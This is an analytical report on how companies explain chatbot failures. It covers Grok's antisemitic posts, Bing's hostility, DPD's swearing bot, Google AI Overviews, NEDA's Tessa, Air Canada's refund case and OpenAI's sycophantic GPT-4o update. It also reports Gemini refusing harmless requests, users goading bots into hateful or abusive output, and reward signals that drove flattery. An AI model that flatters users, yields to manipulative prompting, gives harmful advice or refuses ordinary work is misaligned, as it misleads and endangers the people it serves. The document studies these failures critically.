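Musk's remark about Grok's anti-Semitic posts mainly blames the software, because being "too compliant" is a fault in Grok. But "manipulated" suggests that someone else started the trouble, so The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* was only half right to read the remark as an attempt to blame users. xAI similarly hinted at outside blame when it said that it switched the bot off because of "increased abusive usage".

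NPR found that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. But other antisemitic replies appeared without clear provocation. CBS News observed that Grok also brought up the surname "Steinberg" again after stating that it had misidentified the person, sometimes later in the same conversation.

Musk's explanation and the July 11 account could describe the same failure, since a bot told to reflect the tone of a post will be easy to manipulate. But they differ on where the weakness was. The research on sycophancy suggests that eagerness to please usually comes from training, whereas xAI said the model was not involved.

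### How a few lines can change the output

On X, Grok's model continues a text that includes the system prompt and the posts in the thread. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next word is after a given text. Editing the system prompt changes the text but not the weights, and is much quicker and cheaper than training.

As an invented example, suppose training leaves the odds against a hateful reply to an ordinary post at 10,000 to 1. An instruction to match the thread's tone raises the odds of such a reply 20-fold, and a thread full of abuse raises them 50-fold. If these effects multiply, the odds against a hateful reply fall to 10 to 1, so about one reply in eleven will be hateful. If training had set the original odds against at ten million to 1, the same instruction and thread would leave them at 10,000 to 1.

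In that example, both the prompt and the training are causes. It would be true to say that the model did not change, but another model given the same three lines might not have produced a hateful reply. Also, once a reply opens with a hateful phrase, the model continues from that phrase, so the rest of the reply is more likely to be hateful too.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, which included the "politically incorrect" line, it associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, changes to the prompt had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions,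 although it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

A few sentences can therefore change a model's politics a lot, but within limits. The test also gives a rough idea of what the weekend edit could do by itself. It tilted Grok's survey answers, which is much less extreme than "MechaHitler". But the survey questions did not come with a thread of extremist posts, so the edit may have done more harm on X.

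Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely than the published line to be the main cause. He said developers should prevent hateful output through training or a separate detector, and that relying on a system prompt alone would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". TheZvi was also confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both commented before xAI disclosed the other eleven instructions, so they may have underestimated the prompt's effect, though their point about safeguards still holds.

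Members of the House of Representatives asked xAI why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. Lim replied in August that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" were involved, according to Jewish Insider. Lim's statement that nobody had changed the model that week did not answer the lawmakers' question about what was already in it.

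The July posts are coded as technical attribution because xAI gave a technical cause. But someone at the company had written the three lines, and someone had left them in the code, where an update could reactivate them. A fuller account would have covered those decisions.

xAI did better a few days later with a smaller problem. Its new model, Grok 4, sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". The company explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. It then published the change to the prompt that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison (2025) linked to the exact edit, so any reader could compare the stated cause with the repair. This explanation is technical attribution too, but it comes with evidence.

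Musk went back to blaming users that autumn, when Grok was praising him in absurd terms. PC Gamer reported that he said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok.

### Long chats, system updates and rare questions

Other companies have offered less detailed technical explanations. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, and within days the chatbot was insulting some of them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In a blog post on February 15, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Two days later the company limited users to five questions per session.

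The explanation is plausible, and its second half resembles what xAI said about Grok two years later. Roose's conversation had lasted about two hours, but length cannot have been the whole problem, because Bing had also become hostile in a much shorter exchange, in which a user asked for cinema times and it insisted that the year was still 2022. Microsoft could also have limited sessions before the launch, and it did so quickly enough afterwards to suggest that this would have been easy. The company admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with a search engine for entertainment, which adds a little decision attribution to a mainly technical account.

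In January 2024, a chatbot run by the parcel delivery firm DPD failed to find a missing parcel for Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in Britain, so he asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. It did both. In a brief statement, DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had disabled the AI part of the chat.

DPD could have blamed Beauchamp, who had plainly set out to embarrass it. Microsoft took that approach with Copilot a month later. DPD deserves credit for not blaming him, but blaming an update explains very little, because an update might have replaced the model, removed a filter or deleted an instruction. DPD did not say which, or whether the chatbot would have refused the same requests a day earlier. It could have checked the latter by sending Beauchamp's messages to the old version.

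Google gave a much longer account of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that it put above its search results in the United States in May 2024. One summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another recommended eating a small rock every day. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded in a blog post on May 30 with several causes:

- Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and there was little serious material on the subject. The summary had drawn on a satirical article that another website had republished.
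- The system had sometimes treated sarcastic or joking posts on discussion forums as real advice, which is where the glue came from.
- Some people had typed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.
- Many of the screenshots were fakes, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression and smoking in pregnancy.

Reid mainly blamed the technology, with some blame for users and the websites that Google relied on. She was right to mention the fakes, because engineers would have wasted time trying to repair summaries that never existed, and readers deserved to know that the worst examples were false. Her explanation of the rocks answer is also specific enough to be useful. It describes how a search with few good sources can lead to a confident summary of a joke.

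The argument from rarity is weaker. Google has said for years that about 15% of each day's searches are new, so unusual questions are a normal part of its business. Wanting cheese to stick to a pizza is also ordinary. Reid also reported that summaries broke Google's content policies in fewer than one in seven million distinct searches. That figure covers policy violations, such as harmful or obscene material, and doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong.

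Reid said Google had made more than a dozen improvements, including limits on satire and forum advice. These changes imply that Google's rules for choosing sources had been too loose, and the company was responsible for those rules whatever people typed.

### A vendor's upgrade

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, had published its replies. They recommended cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weighing oneself every week, which is dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to help.

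Academic researchers had designed Tessa to give answers that experts had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI, which let the chatbot compose its own replies. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had not consulted the charity about the change. Michiel Rauws, who founded Cass, replied that the upgrade was part of Cass's contract with NEDA.

NEDA and its vendor could both be right, because a contract may permit upgrades in general terms without the customer realising that one of them will make a scripted program unpredictable. NEDA's claim that the vendor was the immediate cause is convincing, since a program limited to approved answers cannot invent a diet plan.

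As the deployer, NEDA still chose the supplier, accepted the terms and put its name on the service. It was also closing its staffed helpline at the time, which left users with fewer alternatives. The charity could have required notice of any change to how the Tessa chatbot produced its answers, and regularly tested it with the questions users were most likely to ask. A small charity may not have the expertise to do this well, but if a deployer cannot tell that its supplier has replaced the product, the same thing can happen with the next supplier.

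### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada went further than any other company in separating itself from its software. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund within a week of the first purchase.

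Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. The airline argued there that it could not be held liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

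In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that "the chatbot is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained, though news reports often attribute it to Air Canada. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because a chatbot, however interactive, is part of the company's website. The airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

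Comparing the chatbot to a servant or an agent did not help the argument, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

Air Canada also partly blamed the customer, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. As a third defence, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it did not supply the relevant passages.

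Rivers found that Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline, so neither side argued the point in much depth.

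Air Canada's position is hard to place in the four categories. It is closest to technical attribution, since the airline held the software responsible rather than itself, but it did not claim that anything had malfunctioned. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers could decide who should pay without knowing whether a language model had invented the refund rule or an employee had typed it into a script, and the public record still does not show which happened.

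## When do companies blame their own decisions?

Companies sometimes admit that they designed, tested or released a chatbot badly. OpenAI published an unusually detailed admission in May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Google published a shorter one in February 2024, after its chatbot Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Sam Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). Live Science's *'Annoying' version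 of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a more worrying screenshot, in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of someone for coming off their medication.

On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. By late Tuesday, April 29, nobody was using the new version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

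OpenAI also published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that Tuesday. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This was already decision attribution, since OpenAI was describing a choice it had made in training. But OpenAI did not discuss how it had tested the update, whether anyone had objected or why it had gone ahead. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin".

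He was much happier with the postmortem that followed on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reminded him of the reports good engineering teams write after an outage.

### How thumbs-up clicks changed the model

After pretraining, OpenAI shows a model examples of ideal answers to imitate. It then uses reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers that score highly on a combination of reward signals. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

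For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this signal and other changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that such feedback is risky because sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Unlike a stranger comparing two answers, someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good.

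The weight given to the thumbs signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user submits a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the flattering one gets 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two replies tie when the thumbs signal has one third of the weight, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

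Now suppose the thumbs signal stays at 20% and engineers give another 20% to a second new signal that also favours agreeable answers. With either change alone, the honest reply would still score higher, but with both, the flattering reply would. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which tests many adjustments separately and then combines them. The company wrote that each change in the April update had looked beneficial individually.

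OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and did not publish the weights or any experiment that isolated the cause. It could have trained the same update without the thumbs signal and measured how much flattery remained. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. A user who wants praise for an idea isn't malicious, so these tests could easily miss flattery.

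The company also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. These measures could hardly expose a bias towards pleasing people, because they reward answers that please people, as the new training signal did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports experiments in which people who had used sycophantic AI were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use the model again. A flattering model can therefore do well in an A/B test while giving worse advice.

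Expert testers also chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and its favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote, adding that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

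Few companies identify when they could have acted differently or admit what they knew at the time. Another developer could learn from such an account that a vague complaint from experienced testers may deserve more weight than a good A/B result.

Lambert is sympathetic to the decision. He notes that models often feel slightly odd and that engineers are used to trusting measurements over hunches. A company that stopped every launch because somebody felt uneasy would release very little. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI had already said in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Developers can also measure the problem in real use. Anthropic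 found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's personal-guidance conversations about relationships, according to figures Willison quoted in May 2026.

### What OpenAI's employees added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Their reporting suggests that the May postmortem was accurate in outline but incomplete about the pressure on the company, the warnings it had received and the extent of the problem.

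Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that testers preferred the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI had mentioned "usage patterns" in its postmortem, but not that return rates had favoured HH or why they mattered to the business.

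Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they were not thinking about user retention at all. That may be true, but retention could still have shaped the product. If managers choose the version that brings the most people back, they also select whatever makes people return, even if nobody in the training team intended it.

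The testers' warning may also have been clearer than OpenAI suggested. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Employees may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were, now that they know what happened.

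The biggest omission in OpenAI's postmortem is that the version the company restored, a March update called GG, was one of those Altman had just called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The postmortem described GG as having "more balanced responses" and treated the incident as the result of one bad update. The new thumbs signal may explain why ChatGPT got worse in April, but it cannot explain why the previous version was already too flattering.

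There may have been another cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). In the postmortem, OpenAI mentioned editing the system prompt only as a quick repair.

### Gemini's false images

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that generated pictures of people. Users found that requests for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope could produce women or people of colour, and that Gemini sometimes refused to depict white people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after launching it.

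In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, dated February 23, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two problems. The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want more than one ethnicity. The second was that, over time, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and had started refusing harmless requests.

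Raghavan's explanation about tuning is decision attribution, because it describes a choice Google made and gives the reason for it. His remark about caution is closer to technical attribution, because it presents the change as something that happened to the model. Google's staff must have set the training or the rules that made the model cautious, but Raghavan did not say which of these had changed, or when.

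An engineer at another company could still learn that a general preference for variety needs exceptions for historical requests. How to make the repair is less clear, because "tuning" might mean retraining the image model or adding instructions to the user's prompt. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) places the fault in the software guardrails on top of the model, which would make it much easier to fix.

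Towards the end of the post, Raghavan said that all language models hallucinate, or present false information as fact. That poorly explains images that resulted from a deliberate setting. Raghavan also declined to promise that Gemini would never produce offensive pictures again, a promise no developer could honestly have made. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, was disappointed that Raghavan did not make it, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

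Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further four days later in a memo to staff, which Albergotti published in full. He wrote "we got it wrong" and promised structural changes, better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a product misbehave. Those plans imply that the way Google released the feature was part of the problem. In his public post, Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but had not discussed the testing done before its launch.

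The memo gave no details about what went wrong in the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the feature had passed several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it could go wrong. No company can test everything, but trying a few requests for historical figures would have taken little effort. Albergotti thought that competition in AI had pushed Google to develop products faster, which is plausible, but neither executive mentioned this pressure.

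The table compares what the companies told the public.

| | OpenAI, April 29 | OpenAI, May 2 | Google, February 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty choice | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A mix of training changes, a missing test and the release itself | Tuning for variety without exceptions |
| Who decided | "We" | "We" | "We", over a senior executive's signature |
| Pressure on them | No answer | No answer beyond good test results | No answer |
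| Warning before release | No answer | Uneasy testers and earlier discussions of the risk | No answer |
| Testing before release | No answer | A detailed description, without scores | No answer |

### Who was accountable?

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) examined, among other things, whether OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave details on their websites of who was accountable for irresponsible behaviour and how the company had remedied it. They searched the sites in December 2025, months after OpenAI's postmortem.

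None of the four identified anyone at staff, management or board level who was accountable for responsible AI. This finding is narrower than the question suggests because it concerns who holds the job in general, whereas a postmortem should explain who approved a particular release. Aaronson and Moreno also gave no separate result on remedies, so we can't tell from their paper how often companies explain what they fixed.

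Aaronson and Moreno were more hopeful about whether developers respond to users' concerns, because newer models usually described more specific safety procedures than older ones. But this evidence came from asking the chatbots about themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such answers may be wrong. Their sample of four companies was also too small to represent the industry.

### What a full account would contain

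In the Georgetown brief, four former US government technologists listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. They asked what the company knew about sycophancy, who authorised the update, what scores the update needed to pass, how OpenAI checked its fixes, and how it told users that they might have received harmful replies.

Together with the gaps in Google's account, these questions suggest what a full postmortem should include:

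- When the failure began and ended, which versions it affected and roughly how many people used them.
- How the failure happened, with test results showing that the behaviour changes when engineers remove the suspected cause.
- What staff knew beforehand, including any objections, and how managers responded to them.
- Who had the authority to approve the release, what standard they applied, and which deadlines or business goals they were considering.
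- Why the existing tests missed the problem.
- What the company changed, and the results of testing those changes.
- Who may have suffered harm, and what the company has told them.

A company can give the role of the person who approved the release without naming them. Engineers often leave names out of postmortems on purpose, and a reader at another company mainly needs to know what authority and information that person had.

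OpenAI gave a good account of the dates and of why its tests had failed, but only a partial account of the mechanism and the warnings. It did not discuss business goals. It acknowledged that flattery could be dangerous for people's mental health but did not say whether it had looked for anyone who had been hurt. It promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block future launches, though the promise alone does not show that it fixed the problem.

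The blogger TheZvi made a similar complaint about the training in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He wrote that OpenAI had revealed enough about the release to show that its process was "close to a five alarm fire", but much less about how the model had become sycophantic. He also noticed that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. There might be good reasons to keep the data at a lower weight, but other developers would want to know whether OpenAI had tried that and what had happened.

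Some gaps in OpenAI's postmortem are understandable, because the exact reward weights could help competitors and the company published it only a week after finishing the release. But OpenAI could still have reported how much sycophancy each change caused without disclosing the weights, and added later findings to the same page.

### Does candour depend on the harm?

A sceptic could argue that companies admit bad decisions mainly when the harm looks reversible and nobody has come forward as a victim. The two cases fit this view because OpenAI could restore an older model, Google could switch off a feature, and neither company was answering a named person who had been seriously injured. But when OpenAI responded to the Raine family in court that November, it blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

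But that answer was a legal defence, so the contrast may be due more to the lawsuit than to the severity of the harm. Whether the company has anyone else to blame also matters. People who asked ChatGPT ordinary questions got flattery, and people who asked Gemini for a Viking got a false picture. The companies could not plausibly blame those users, and they could not blame a supplier because they had built the models themselves.

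Companies are not always candid when the stakes are low. DPD's swearing chatbot caused little more than embarrassment, yet the company made only a brief remark about a system update. The sceptic could more plausibly claim that serious harm discourages companies from admitting fault, but a handful of prominent incidents cannot show whether the cause is the harm itself or the fear of being sued.

The harm from the April update may also have looked more reversible than it was. Restoring an older model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, for example by stopping medication. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They do not tie these cases to the few days when HH was in use. Most of what the public now knows about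 such crises came out after May 2, so OpenAI wrote its most candid account before it had to explain them.

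## What does a company gain or lose by shifting blame?

When a company explains a chatbot failure, its audience includes its customers and the lawyers of anyone who was hurt. Blaming someone else seems to help a company's reputation less than apologising does. In court, however, a company can save a lot of money by showing that the user or a supplier was at fault.

### Blaming users politely

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 failures of AI systems, along with the companies' statements and the press coverage. Several strategies from earlier research on corporate crises could also work for AI failures, while others tended not to. They also identified a newer strategy, which they called mirroring, in which companies take advantage of the uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. The company denies responsibility and points to the public's misuse of the technology, so mirroring is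 a form of user attribution.

A review of real cases cannot show that blaming users causes more favorable press coverage. Companies are more likely to blame users when the users did behave badly, and journalists may be gentler with those companies for the same reason.

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They gave 586 Americans a news story about a chatbot failure at a fictitious airline. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Every participant then read a reply in which the airline denied responsibility and blamed its customers. In some replies, it also expressed empathy for them. Participants then rated how much they sympathized with the airline and how good its reputation was, on scales from 1 to 7.

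| Whom the news story blamed | Did the reply express empathy? | Empathy for the airline | Airline's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | No | 3.27 | 3.96 |
| Customers | Yes | 3.67 | 4.28 |
| The airline, chatbot or developer | No | 2.48 | 3.46 |
| The airline, chatbot or developer | Yes | 3.67 | 4.29 |

The paper's description of its design groups the news stories by separating the airline from everyone else, but its results separate the customers from everyone else. The table uses the grouping from the results, which also fits the paper's conclusion.

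The airline had the worst reputation when it blamed customers without empathy after the press had blamed someone else. Adding empathy raised its reputation by 0.83 points in that situation, and by 0.32 points when the press had already blamed the customers. Empathy removed the penalty for contradicting the press, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good journalism will make companies more honest.

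Real incidents are harder for companies in at least one way, because customers can publicly dispute the company's account. Colin Fraser did this when he denied Microsoft's claim that users had tricked Copilot, while the airline's customers had no chance to answer. Sympathy may seem insincere once the person receiving it has disputed the facts.

The experiment's main limit is that the airline denied responsibility in every version. A kind denial worked better than a cold one, but the experiment can't show whether denial works better than an apology.

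Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, compared denial, excuse and apology. In the experiment, 532 people read about Hexxa, a fictitious company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. Hexxa either denied ever using the tool to evaluate candidates, said that the results did not reflect its values and that it had not meant to discriminate, or admitted the problem and promised to find a solution.

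On a seven-point scale, Hexxa's reputation fell from 4.18 to 3.83 after the denial, changed little after the excuse (4.05 to 4.15), and rose from 4.02 to 5.02 after the apology. All three strategies had better results when the message showed more care for the people affected, much as empathy helped the airline.

It is odd for a company to be more admired after a discrimination scandal than before it. Participants had only just heard of Hexxa, so their first ratings probably meant little, and a famous company might not gain as much. The apology also included a promise to fix the problem, so participants may have been responding more to the promise than to the admission. Hexxa's denial disputed the facts without blaming users, so it allows only an indirect comparison with mirroring.

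PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes another study by Choi, in which denial was again the least effective strategy but apologies and excuses did not differ significantly. Choi concluded that acknowledging the problem may be what matters. If so, a company could keep most of the benefit of an apology by admitting to a bug, without discussing the decisions behind it.

### Do people forgive software more easily than staff?

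A company that accepts that something went wrong internally may still choose whether to blame its software or its staff. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people usually react less harshly when the software is at fault. In their preliminary study, 403 participants read about an investment firm, and some learned that it had lost its customers' money. Attitudes towards the firm averaged 4.55 out of 7 when an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 when a manager had. When there was no mistake, relying on algorithms rather than people made no significant difference to attitudes.

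The effect also appeared in an experiment with real money. Participants could donate part of their pay to the World Health Organization through an electronics company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 20.71 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.84 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people see an algorithm as less able than a person to form intentions and act on them, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and are less angry with the brand. In a study of a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, participants rated an algorithm's responsibility at 4.53 and the employees' at 5.11.

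This advantage disappeared when the software seemed more human. The table gives average attitudes towards the organisation in four of the experiments.

| What participants read about | After a software error | After a human error |
|---|---|---|
| An investment program with no name | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same program, called "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| An algorithm that showed Twitter users offensive posts | 4.76 | 4.20 |
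| The same, described as a machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A stylist that chose clothes without consulting the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| A stylist that chose them together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| A university's errors over applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| A university's errors over applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |

A modern chatbot has nearly all of the features that removed the advantage of blaming software. It often has a name, it learned from data, it holds conversations, and people ask it about matters of taste and judgement. Srinivasan and Abi give customer service chatbots as an example of interactive software. A company that blames its chatbot should therefore expect less forgiveness than one that blames a spreadsheet. We can only guess how much less, because the researchers tested the features one at a time and described the software in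 only a few sentences.

De Freitas (2025) likewise reports in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people judge humanised AI more harshly and blame a company more when it has overstated what its AI can do. A company that has advertised its chatbot as a friend or an expert will find it awkward to explain after a failure that the chatbot was only software.

One of Srinivasan and Abi's results could discourage companies from making useful repairs, or at least from talking about them. When Fiat Chrysler's algorithm was at fault, participants rated the brand 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. The researchers advise marketers not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error. A company that followed this advice would announce a new filter but not its new human reviewers, even if the reviewers were preventing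 more harm.

### Whom the public blames

YouGov asked over 18,000 people in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, and 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% blamed customers, and another 3% thought nobody was to blame.

Deployers therefore have little to gain with the public by blaming their suppliers, as the National Eating Disorders Association did over Tessa. Across the 17 markets, 71% of people said companies should generally be responsible for their chatbots' errors, only slightly fewer than said so for customer service staff (76%) and websites (79%). The figure for chatbots ranged from 57% in France to 81% in Great Britain.

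A company that blames its users starts with public opinion against it, but good evidence of deliberate abuse could change people's minds. YouGov found that 3% of respondents blamed customers, but it asked about wrong information in general, so respondents had no reason to imagine a customer trying to trick the chatbot. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user more than the AI system once the user had explicitly ordered it to hack bank accounts.

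People may well blame the software for the mistake and still expect the company to answer for it. This would explain the apparent conflict between De Freitas's finding that people tend to blame the AI first and the YouGov survey, whose published results include no figure for the chatbot itself.

### What deflecting blame cost Amazon

Attitudes in an experiment may have little effect on a company's business. Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, looked at what happened to four large companies that faced similar criticism over facial recognition, the technology that identifies people from images of their faces. Critics said that these systems were biased, invaded privacy or lent themselves to abuse. From 166 press reports and 48 company documents, Wen and Holweg identified four types of response, running from the most defensive to the most accommodating:

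- Amazon chose deflection. When the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's system had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with criminals, the company replied that the testers had not used it properly. It also made its police customers responsible for using the system lawfully.
- IBM chose improvement. It accepted research showing that its system was much less accurate for darker-skinned women, and reported a nearly tenfold cut in errors five months later. It then caused a new scandal by building a more diverse set of training images from people's online photographs without their consent.
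- Microsoft chose validation, which meant asking outsiders to judge what was acceptable. It called for government regulation and hired a former US attorney general to audit a company it had invested in.
- Google chose pre-emption. It stopped selling facial recognition well before its competitors and later welcomed a proposed ban in the European Union.

Wen and Holweg compared share prices and the tone of news coverage before and after the criticism. They found short-term changes but no significant long-term effect for any of the four companies. Amazon's share price stayed stable after its 2019 statements, and public sentiment dipped only temporarily.

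Deflection did Amazon no visible lasting harm, but the comparison is a weak test. It covers only the four weeks before and after the first critical report, so it would miss a slow loss of trust. It also centres on the criticism, which often came months before the company's main response. All four companies are so large that one product could hardly move their share price. Facial recognition brought Amazon about $3 million in 2018, when its cloud business earned $25.7 billion. Those figures also cast doubt on Wen and Holweg's suggestion that Amazon defended the product because of its financial importance, although they point out that Amazon expected sales to grow quickly.

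By blaming its customers, Amazon delayed suspending police use of its system for about two years, until June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd.

### What counts as an admission in court?

Many chatbot lawsuits are in California, so the state's liability rules strongly influence what companies are willing to say. In a negligence claim there, the main question about the company's conduct is whether it failed to use reasonable care in overseeing or deploying the AI, according to a California Legislature analysis.

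Under strict product liability, the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless.

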